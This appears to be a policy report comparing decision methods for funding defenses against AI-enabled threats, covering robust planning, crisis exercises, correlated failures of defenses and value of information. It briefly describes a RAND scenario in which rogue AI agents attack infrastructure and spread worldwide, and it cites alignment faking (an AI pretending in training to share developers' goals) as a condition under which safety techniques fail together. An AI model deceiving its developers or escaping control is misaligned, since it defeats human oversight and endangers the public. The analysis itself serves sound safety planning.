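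In another comparison, this one from biosecurity, Matthias Troffaes and John Paul Gosling (2012) studied how many animals customs officers should test for exotic diseases when testing all of them costs too much. They used info-gap, Bayesian statistics and imprecise probability theory, which works with a set of probability distributions. Under fairly general conditions, every info-gap solution is also acceptable under a suitable imprecise-probability model, according to the abstract in Technion's *National Security*, a list of info-gap research. A solution is acceptable if no other option has a better expected result under every distribution in the set. The info-gap answer is therefore one of several that a planner with a range of probabilities could defend.

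### Info-gap studies of security decisions

Info-gap researchers have studied some security choices similar to the one between broad and tailored defenses. In *An Info-Gap Approach to Policy Selection for Bio-terror Response*, Yoffe and Ben-Haim (2006) consider how to respond to a biological attack when the infection rate is highly uncertain. They show that the result predicted for a policy from the best estimates has zero robustness, because any error in the wrong direction makes the real result worse. They also prove a theorem about when planners should reverse their preference between two policies.

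Ben-Haim (2023), in *Epidemiology with Uncertainty*, gives a worked example of such a reversal. An innovative, high-tech response to an outbreak competes with a more familiar one. In his simplified epidemic model, the number of deaths is approximately

*N* = *D* · [*I*(0) + *g*]

where *I*(0) is the number of people infected at the start, *g* is the number infected later, and *D* is the share of infected people who die. The innovative policy has 1,000 initial and 1,000 later infections, and the familiar policy has 1,300 and 800. With a death rate of 30 percent, the estimates are 600 deaths for the innovative policy and 630 for the familiar one.

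The uncertainty is in how the number of people still susceptible to the disease changes over time. If the estimate of that number is wrong by a fraction *h*, deaths can rise by 300*h* under the innovative policy and 240*h* under the familiar one. At an error of 50 percent, the worst case is 750 deaths under either policy. Officials who must keep deaths below 750 should therefore choose the innovative policy, and those who can accept more should choose the familiar one, because in each case that policy tolerates a larger error.

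This calculation assumes the same error for both policies, even though officials have less experience with the innovative one. If the innovative policy's error were one and a half times as large, the switch would come at about 664 deaths instead of 750. Estimates for a new tailored defense against AI-enabled attacks are probably also worse than those for familiar measures such as backups, so the difference in error matters when comparing them.

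*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2015) models a country that divides its defense spending between high-tech forces, with precision weapons and satellites, and large traditional forces. The model assumes that high-tech forces limit the damage from most attacks but are more likely to fail catastrophically, while traditional forces do worse on average but protect better against extreme damage. Both kinds of spending also make an attack less likely. If the country spends 10 percent of national income on defense, split equally between the two, the chance of an attack within a decade is just under 40 percent, and the expected loss from an attack is equivalent to 33 percent of a year's consumption.

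A government that trusts these estimates and maximizes expected utility spends 8.4 percent of national income on defense, slightly more than half of it on high-tech forces. The table shows the effect of accepting a worse result than that optimum in return for robustness to errors in the estimates. The accepted loss is a share of consumption, and the tolerable error applies to both the probability of attack and the distribution of damage.

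| Accepted loss | Tolerable error | High-tech spending | Traditional spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 17.9% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 39.2% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| 15% | 66.0% | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 107.1% | 11.4% | 22.1% |

Planning for robustness raises traditional forces' share of the budget from 45 to 66 percent. By analogy, an agency that distrusts its threat estimates should put more into whichever defense prevents the worst outcomes, which will often be the broad one.

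However, the inputs are hypothetical, and the result follows largely from the assumption that traditional forces prevent extreme damage. If a tailored vaccine were the only protection against the worst pathogen, the same reasoning would favor the vaccine. The government in the model also gains robustness by spending much more, up to a third of national income in the last row. An agency with a fixed budget can't do that, and the table doesn't show how it should divide its budget. Ben-Gad and colleagues suggest that their model may explain how governments allocate defense spending, but a preference for large traditional forces could equally come from habit or lobbying.

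Ben-Haim has since written an info-gap paper on specialization, *How Much Specialization?* (2024), for *Military Operations Research*. Earlier, he and Lior Davidovitch used info-gap to study police profiling, using the example of drivers who run red lights. Profiling can increase both arrests and total crime, because people outside the profiled group respond by breaking the law more often. Police don't know how strong that response will be. A tailored defense that displaces attackers creates a similar problem.

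### Exploratory modeling for AI

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied the whole RDM procedure to an AI defense plan. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the suitability of RDM and related techniques for the most advanced AI systems is largely untested and depends heavily on context. The paper focuses mainly on companies' decisions, such as whether to release a model, but a government choosing between defenses has no better track record to draw on.

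Most work on AI risk has taken a different approach from robust decision making (RDM). Jackson, Raman and Kryś (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, review five research traditions, none of them RDM. The two leading proposals they compare are scenario-based risk estimation and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm cannot support real trade-offs.

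That is right about harm, since RDM requires an estimate of the loss in each future, but too strong about likelihood. In the simulation above, advisers could choose between the broad and cyber-tailored plans by agreeing only that large attacks had a probability below 0.51. If their estimates fell on both sides of that number, they would have to argue about probabilities again.

Some recent papers are closer to RDM. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around." *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM by name. It proposes that governments write a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities each would require. The list would be far longer than any budget could cover, so governments would favor capabilities that are valuable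 in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that RDM works for AI.

The closest thing to large-scale simulation may be *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), which used generative AI to rewrite and evaluate scenarios because doing so without AI would have been too expensive. This method could help an agency come up with futures that its staff would have missed. But a language model's evaluation of a written scenario is harder to check than a formula for the loss, and the model may repeat the same mistake across a thousand evaluations.

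Free programs such as the Exploratory Modeling Workbench can already run the simulations and the scenario discovery. The main obstacle is that agencies lack a credible model of how much harm AI-enabled attacks would do and how much each defense would reduce it. If several agencies adopted the same model because it was the only one available, they could all end up with the same blind spots.

### Dependence on the model and the range of futures

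Simulating thousands of futures can make a result look more solid than it is. In the simulation, the attack was between half and one and a half times as severe as expected. If the assumed range is instead one to two times as severe as expected, the broad plan fails in 88 percent of futures and the cyber-tailored plan in 69 percent, which reverses their ranking even though the defenses are the same. An agency should ask for results over several ranges and be suspicious if a recommendation depends on one of them.

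Robalino and Lempert could use fifty years of data to exclude implausible futures. Analysts of AI threats have much less historical data, so they must either include a very wide range of futures, in which case every plan may fail in at least one of them, or narrow the range using the kind of judgment that RDM was supposed to make less important.

Unforeseen threats are a deeper problem, because nobody has put them in the model or in the range of futures. The mismatch *m* only partly solves this, because it includes attacks unlike the forecast but the formula still assumes that the broad plan would keep the loss from such an attack to about 50. Analysts can do somewhat better by simulating consequences, such as two weeks without electricity or the loss of a third of hospital staff, instead of named threats. That would test a plan against any cause of those consequences, including unforeseen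 ones, but not against unforeseen kinds of damage.

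## Experiments and crisis exercises with decision-makers

Robust decision methods may not change what an agency decides, even if it pays for thousands of simulations. To test whether they do, some researchers run experiments in which people see different descriptions of the same uncertainty. Others put officials through an imagined crisis and record what they decide and what they wish they had prepared. Neither kind of study measures whether the chosen defenses would have worked.

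### Scenarios compared with forecasts

In the most direct experiment, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. Participants used one of two versions of a decision-support tool. According to a Columbia University page on the planned research, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the forecast version would present best-estimate probabilities and the other would present alternative scenarios. Both versions encouraged people to explore a large and varied set of strategies.

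The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy, meaning one that performed well over the full range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

The researchers set out to test the idea, described in Columbia University's grant summary *Subaward*, that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. The experiment found no difference in exploration, so it gives little support to the claim that scenarios help people find more options. However, a tool that pushes everyone to explore may leave scenarios little to add. The experiment does support the claim that scenarios change how people weigh the options they already have.

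A shift toward robust choices is not always an improvement. In the running example, someone who concentrates on the worst futures will tend to pick the broad plan. If the probability of the cyberattack were 0.9, that plan would have an expected loss of 41, compared with 18.5 for the cyber-tailored plan. In the fishery, the researchers planned to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy. They could treat that strategy as the right answer because the fishery was hypothetical, but nobody knows the right answer for AI threats.

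### Describing the futures in which a plan fails

In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) studied scenario discovery, the step of robust decision making (RDM) that finds where a plan fails. In the earlier simulation, widening the box for the cyber-tailored plan captured more of its failures but also more of its successes.

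An analyst can identify failures more accurately by combining the two inputs, for example by flagging every future where the mismatch *m* plus 0.7 times the severity *s* is above 1.25. This rule catches 96 percent of the failures, and the plan fails in 94 percent of the futures it flags. The method is called rotating the inputs, because it amounts to drawing the box at an angle. The rule has only one condition, but few officials would have a feel for what "mismatch plus 0.7 times severity" means.

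Parker and colleagues found much the same difficulty in two experiments. Users preferred the extra accuracy and simplicity that rotation provides, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. They would probably accept adding repair costs at hospitals to repair costs at power stations, but probably not adding severity to mismatch.

They also interviewed experts, who found scenarios developed with qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. The experts thought computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding tradeoffs and making choices. An agency could reasonably start with qualitative scenarios and use computer-derived ones later. But people can like a scenario or find it informative without making better choices because of it.

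### Planners judging real investments

There is less evidence about professionals. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment, all with students. After using scenarios, MBA students in one experiment became less confident, giving wider ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as market share, while psychology undergraduates in another became more confident in their forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate. In the third, scenarios reduced framing bias (the influence of a problem's wording) and participants rated their own decisions more highly.

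Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments at US transportation agencies. Company executives, government planners and other invited experts judged whether an agency should invest in particular highways, rail lines and ports over the next 30 years. They knew the agency would use their advice. Each expert first answered a questionnaire, then spent the morning in a group working on one scenario. After lunch, the groups presented their scenarios and conclusions to each other. The experts answered the same questions again after each half of the day.

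Experts revised many of their judgments after scenario workshops, but their overall confidence hardly changed. At a state transportation department, they changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55 percent of 343 judgments. Recommendations to invest fell from 274 to 249, but the overall distribution of confidence did not change significantly. At an ocean port, experts changed almost 70 percent of 285 judgments, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

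The direction of the changes matters more for defense planning. Experts favored an investment more after working on a scenario in which it was useful, and less after working on one in which it was not. After considering several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments. That would favor something like the staged plan, which keeps a countermeasure ready without finishing it.

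These studies had no control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone who came, so some of the changes may have come from a day of talking to knowledgeable colleagues. The effect of the single scenario is more credible because the researchers randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organization. However, everyone in a group also heard the same discussion. If the effect carries over to AI threats, an agency that has its staff think through a single pandemic scenario should expect them to become more enthusiastic about pandemic defenses.

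Scenarios may change what people think without changing the budget. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* notes that well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people involved or have little connection to the organizations that should use them.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are closer to the decisions in this field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it is often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Girven, who works on the program, describes 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year and says the program aims for preparedness rather than prediction.

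Each exercise lasts two hours and usually has 10 to 16 participants. They typically play the members of a National Security Council committee that advises the US president, with a facilitator as the national security advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss options and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again and make a new recommendation. Afterward, RAND analysts search the notes for disputed judgments, missing capabilities and plans that participants wanted to have ready.

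*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario, which begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide.

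Participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they saw it as an act of war that called for an assertive response, perhaps including rapid mobilization near Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Since the United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, participants considered rapid attribution essential.

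They also looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyberdefenses around critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots. The term is stricter in decision analysis, where the benefits of a no-regret measure must exceed its costs in every future considered. Isolating a data center that turned out not to be compromised could be very expensive. The participants were also comparing possible culprits after an attack had happened, so their list doesn't show that the same steps would be worth taking if no attack came.

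*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus generated with AI, causing a global pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI had fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning. A secondhand summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), published under the same title, adds that they consistently favored building resilience, including with more medical countermeasures, because containing the AI capabilities seemed infeasible.

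The *Two Moonshots* scenario is about competition more than attack. China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, then a US company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants across six runs often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up US development or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China. These positions all depended on technical claims that the government in the scenario had trouble checking.

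*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent exercises that used the same method. There was one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has some leverage over the model's developer, but loses this advantage when an equally capable competing model appears that anyone can download. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

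RAND's reports don't classify the missing capabilities by breadth, but most are easy to place.

| Exercise | Useful against many threats | More specific to the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Attribution of attacks; secure communications; backups for finance, food and health care; plans for informing the public | Targeted shutdown of robots and vehicles; ways to counterattack a rogue AI agent |
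| Viral Uplift | Intelligence and counterintelligence; surveillance for disease outbreaks | Monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities |
| Two Moonshots | Independent checks on claims about AI; arrangements for working with AI companies | Assessment of whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead |
| European exercises | Crisis thresholds; reviews of cyberdefenses; independent evaluation of AI models; crisis communications | Ways to limit misuse of a freely downloadable model |

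Some of these are broad only within one field. Disease surveillance can detect both natural and engineered outbreaks, but it won't help with a blackout. Attribution is unusual because it doesn't reduce harm by itself. It helps a government choose a response, so it is of little use if the right response isn't available.

### How much weight the exercises deserve

The exercises help agencies find problems that a loss table leaves out, though they don't produce statistics. In one Robot Insurgency run, participants noticed that their response required large-scale coordination over communication networks that the AI agents had probably compromised. Participants in two runs disagreed over whether the public should destroy machines that might be dangerous, since this could also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

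The results are less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. Participants could ask for attribution, backups and secure communications without giving anything up, so a capability's place on the list doesn't show what they would have sacrificed for it. The format also favors crisis response, because play begins after the attack and the near-term setting leaves little time for defenses that take long to build. Smith and colleagues chose this format partly because they expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises. Some exercises do ask participants to consider how they could have prevented the events.

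RAND also chose the threat and the participants. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts filled the rest. One run had 11 analysts and one official, while another had only officials. RAND looked for people with relevant experience or an interest in AI policy, and they may take an AI crisis more seriously than the officials who would have to pay for defenses.

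The transportation experiments suggest that people may favor investments that are useful in the scenario they have just discussed. If so, people who play a pandemic scenario will probably ask for disease surveillance, and people who play a cyberattack will probably ask for backups. The top priority in a single scenario is therefore weak evidence for funding it first. Needs that come up in several scenarios are better evidence for broad defenses. In Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises, officials wanted independent technical expertise on AI and better arrangements with AI companies. But RAND helped design all of these exercises, and people playing senior officials will naturally notice gaps in information and coordination.

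RAND plans to compare results across scenarios and to run Robot Insurgency again with changes, such as giving participants the ability to attribute the attack quickly. If it randomly assigned groups to play with or without that ability, it could measure how much attribution changes their decisions. A similar design could test the decision methods. Some groups would plan for the most likely threat and others for a range of futures. Each group would divide the same budget between broad and tailored defenses before learning which crisis it faced.

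## Measurements of defenses failing together

Every loss table so far gives the losses if the defenses work as designed. But defenses sometimes fail, and a second one is a good backup only if it usually keeps working when the first fails. *Correlated failure* is the tendency of defenses to fail in the same circumstances. An agency can easily miss it, because a list of ten defenses looks reassuring even if one fault would disable them all.

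### How correlation weakens a backup

Suppose a hospital has two layers of defense against the same attack, and the attack succeeds only if both fail. Each layer fails with probability *f*. If the failures are independent, both layers fail with probability *f*². If they have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 for failures that always coincide, the probability is

*f*² + *r* · *f*(1 − *f*)

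The table gives the results for layers that each fail 10 percent of the time.

| Correlation | Chance that both layers fail | Chance that the second fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If two layers each fail 10 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.3 between their failures raises the joint failure rate from 1 percent to 3.7 percent, almost four times the rate for independent layers. A less reliable second layer can therefore be the better backup if it fails independently of the first. One that failed 20 percent of the time would bring joint failures down to 2 percent.

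The assumption that layers fail independently becomes more misleading as the number of layers grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they are perfectly correlated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that multiplying the layers' miss rates works only if the layers fail independently.

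The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. Nobody could run enough trials to check a one-in-ten-billion probability of failure.

### Spreading money over threats and layering defenses

Layering defenses against one type of threat makes a particular attack less likely to succeed, but the agency may have prepared for the wrong attack. Spreading the budget over several types of threat protects against that mistake.

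Correlated failures raise the expected loss when defenses are layered against a single attack, but not when each defense protects against a separate attack. Suppose two defenses each fail 10 percent of the time. If two separate attacks occur and each would cause a loss of 50 if its defense failed, the expected loss is 10 whatever the correlation. Compared with independent failures, a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance of losing the full 100 from 1 percent to 3.7 percent. If the defenses are instead layered against a single attack that would cause a loss of 100 if both failed, the same correlation raises the expected loss from 1 to 3.7.

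Spreading money over AI threat types has two further limits. The threats may arrive together, because a single, more capable AI model could make both cyberattacks and pathogens easier to produce. The money also covers only forecast threats. In the running example, splitting the budget evenly between the cyber-tailored and bio-tailored plans would give losses of about 45 for the cyberattack, 55 for the pathogen and 100 for the unforeseen threat. The broad plan does better in all three futures, with losses of 40, 50 and 50.

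A shared dependency undermines both strategies. Suppose two defenses run on the same cloud service, which is down 3 percent of the time, and other faults bring each defense's total failure rate to 10 percent. Even if those other faults are independent, both defenses fail together 3.5 percent of the time, about as often as if their failures had a correlation of 0.3. Adding more defenses on the same service cannot bring the rate at which all of them fail together below 3 percent.

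The dependency could also be an AI provider whose model runs both a malware filter and a tool that screens DNA orders, or it could be a warning system. If an agency holds one option on a cyber countermeasure and another on a vaccine, and the same office has to give the warning for both, one late warning could make both useless.

### Programs written separately

The classic evidence on correlated failure comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the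 main test of a million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The published test statistic implies that independent programs would have done so on only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so having teams at separate universities didn't prevent them. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working alone make the same mistakes there. They noted that the result might not extend to other programs and did not claim that voting was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and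 the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They varied the agent system, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial trial. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. They used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

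Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs can outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members made the same errors.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

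Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Attackers look for unusual inputs, so a correlation measured under ordinary conditions may be lower than the correlation under attack.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a single security product failed at many organizations at once. CrowdStrike had released a faulty update to Falcon, its software that watches computers for signs of attack, and the update made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. It was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

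The effects were much larger than that percentage suggests. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, air travel suffered and hospitals canceled appointments. An agency that measures its dependence on a supplier by counting devices could miss that many of them belong to hospitals and airlines.

Falcon is a fairly broad defense because it looks for suspicious activity in general. The Hacker News (2024) traced the fault to a new feature for detecting novel attack techniques, which is what a buyer of broad defenses would want. The main error was a mismatch in the number of inputs the software handled. Because Falcon has deep access to the operating system, its failure also stopped the computers it was protecting. The joint-failure formula treats a failed defense as merely absent, so it leaves out the serious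 harm that a defense with this much access can do even when nobody attacks.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Some newer defenses use language models to flag malicious code or check another model's work. Measurements give little reason to expect that combining models from different companies will prevent them from failing together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors make models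 less useful for checking each other, because a model that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct.

These percentages cover only cases in which both models were wrong, so they are not values of *r*. Part of the agreement also arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this using other models' answers to the same questions. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, it still found more shared errors than chance would explain.

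Tieman and Markou also tried to identify models that fail differently. They compressed pairs of texts from different models together, because texts with common patterns take up less space when combined. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they found that the most dissimilar pairs had 48 percent less excess shared error than the most similar ones. They found almost no such drop when they sorted pairs by differences in the meaning of their answers. An agency could use the compression test to choose models, though nobody has yet shown that groups chosen this way perform better.

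Several studies convert the correlation into *effective votes*, the number of independent judges who would provide as much evidence as the whole panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses the formula

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Its 21 AI judges had a correlation of 0.36, so they were worth about 2.6 votes. Any number of additional judges with the same correlation would leave the total below 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates 2.0 to 2.5 votes for nine judges from seven model families. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) puts a panel of 32 at about two.

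Evidence that such panels are worth using is mixed. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

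Adding weaker models can help if they make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six of the most advanced models were worth only 1.88 votes on one test. Errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Adding five less accurate models that anyone can download raised the total to 3.83 votes. All of these studies used exam questions or judgments about text, so the correlations for AI defenses under attack remain unknown.

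Correlated errors could also affect threat warnings. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. This probably overstates the problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, an agency that asks three models which threat is coming shouldn't treat their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence.

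### Alignment techniques with shared failure conditions

Dung and Mai asked whether alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend, would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques against seven such conditions. One is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and another is a system that pretends during training to share its developers' goals. They divided the techniques into three groups according to cost, including any loss of performance:

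- The cheap techniques share almost all their failure conditions. They are training on human ratings (RLHF), training on another AI's ratings (RLAIF), and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- The expensive techniques are not prone to the same failure conditions as the cheap ones. They are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and use the results to train a stronger one.
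- The techniques of moderate cost largely make up for each other's weaknesses. They are debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the techniques companies can most easily apply today is highly risky. They also argue that researchers should often favor a technique that fails under different conditions from other techniques over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as they do. This is one argument for hedging across research agendas.

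They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measurement. Two techniques that share a failure condition may not both fail every time it occurs, so the classification can't supply a value of *r*. But it is a good reason not to multiply the techniques' failure rates as if they were independent.

### Common platforms and separate defenses

A single broad platform can be a common point of failure for everything it protects, and relying on a single vaccine platform raises the same concern. Buying several tailored defenses doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because they may depend on the same AI model. If a malware filter, a detector of fake recordings and a DNA-screening tool all use one model, a single outage could stop all three.

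There are still good arguments for standardizing. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that producing *N* independent versions of a program costs around *N* times as much as producing one, although language models have made each version much cheaper. With a common platform, staff need to learn only one system, and one repair can work everywhere. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows computers online with Falcon was above 97 percent of its earlier level by July 24 and about 99 percent by July 29. This suggests a fairly quick recovery, but the percentages include computers that never crashed, and they can't be used to judge how a mixture of products would have performed.

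In the running example, suppose the broad package depends on one platform that has a 5 percent chance of failing during a cyberattack, which would leave a loss of 100. The expected loss from the attack is then 43 instead of 40. If the agency splits the package between two independent platforms that each provide half the protection, the expected loss is still 43. The chance that at least one platform fails rises to almost 10 percent, but the chance of losing all protection falls to 0.25 percent. If the platforms' failures have a correlation of 0.3, the chance of losing all protection falls only to about 1.7 percent.

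If running two platforms also reduces protection by a tenth, the expected loss rises to 48.7. The agency would then be accepting 5.7 more expected loss to make total failure rarer. That may be worthwhile if total failure would close every hospital in a region, but not if technicians could restore the platform within an hour.

An agency can also keep a common platform and limit the damage from a failure by sending updates to a small group of computers first and keeping backups that work without the platform. To find overlooked dependencies, it can also simulate futures in which a cloud service, an AI provider or the warning office fails, and count how many of its defenses stop working in each.

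## What threat forecasts are worth and how good they have been

The agency can also pay for intelligence work, tests of new AI models or laboratory experiments to find out which threat is coming, but each leaves less money for defenses. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first, and it is the most the agency should pay for that information.

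### Calculating the value of information

Take the four original plans, with a probability of 0.6 for the cyberattack and 0.2 for each of the other two futures. The mixed plan is the best choice on these odds, with an expected loss of 40.8. Now suppose the agency could learn for certain which future was coming before it spent anything. It would buy the cyber-tailored plan for the cyberattack, the bio-tailored plan for the pathogen and the broad plan for the unforeseen threat. The expected loss would be

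0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 20

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 40.8 − 20 = 20.8. Of this, 14.8 comes from learning whether the cyberattack is coming, and 6 from learning whether the alternative is the pathogen. If the bio-tailored plan weren't available, the second part would be worth nothing, because information has value only if it can change the choice, and the agency would buy the broad plan against either threat.

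Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test indicates whether the cyberattack is coming and is right 80 percent of the time, both when the attack is coming and when it isn't.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 |
| Probability of the cyberattack afterward | 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.86 | 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27 |
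| Best plan | Cyber-tailored | Broad |
| Expected loss | 22.1 | 47.3 |

Weighting the two losses by the chance of each result gives 33.2, so the test is worth 7.6.

A test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth much less. A positive result raises the probability of the cyberattack only to 0.69, and a negative one lowers it to 0.5. The agency would still switch from the mixed plan after either result, but the new plan would be only slightly better. The test therefore lowers the expected loss by just 0.4, to 40.4. A test that is right 58 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the mixed plan is best after either result.

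Even a good test can be worthless to someone who is already confident. If the agency started with a probability of 0.9 for the cyberattack, a negative result from the 80 percent test would lower it to 0.69. The cyber-tailored plan would still be the best choice, so the agency would have no reason to pay for the test.

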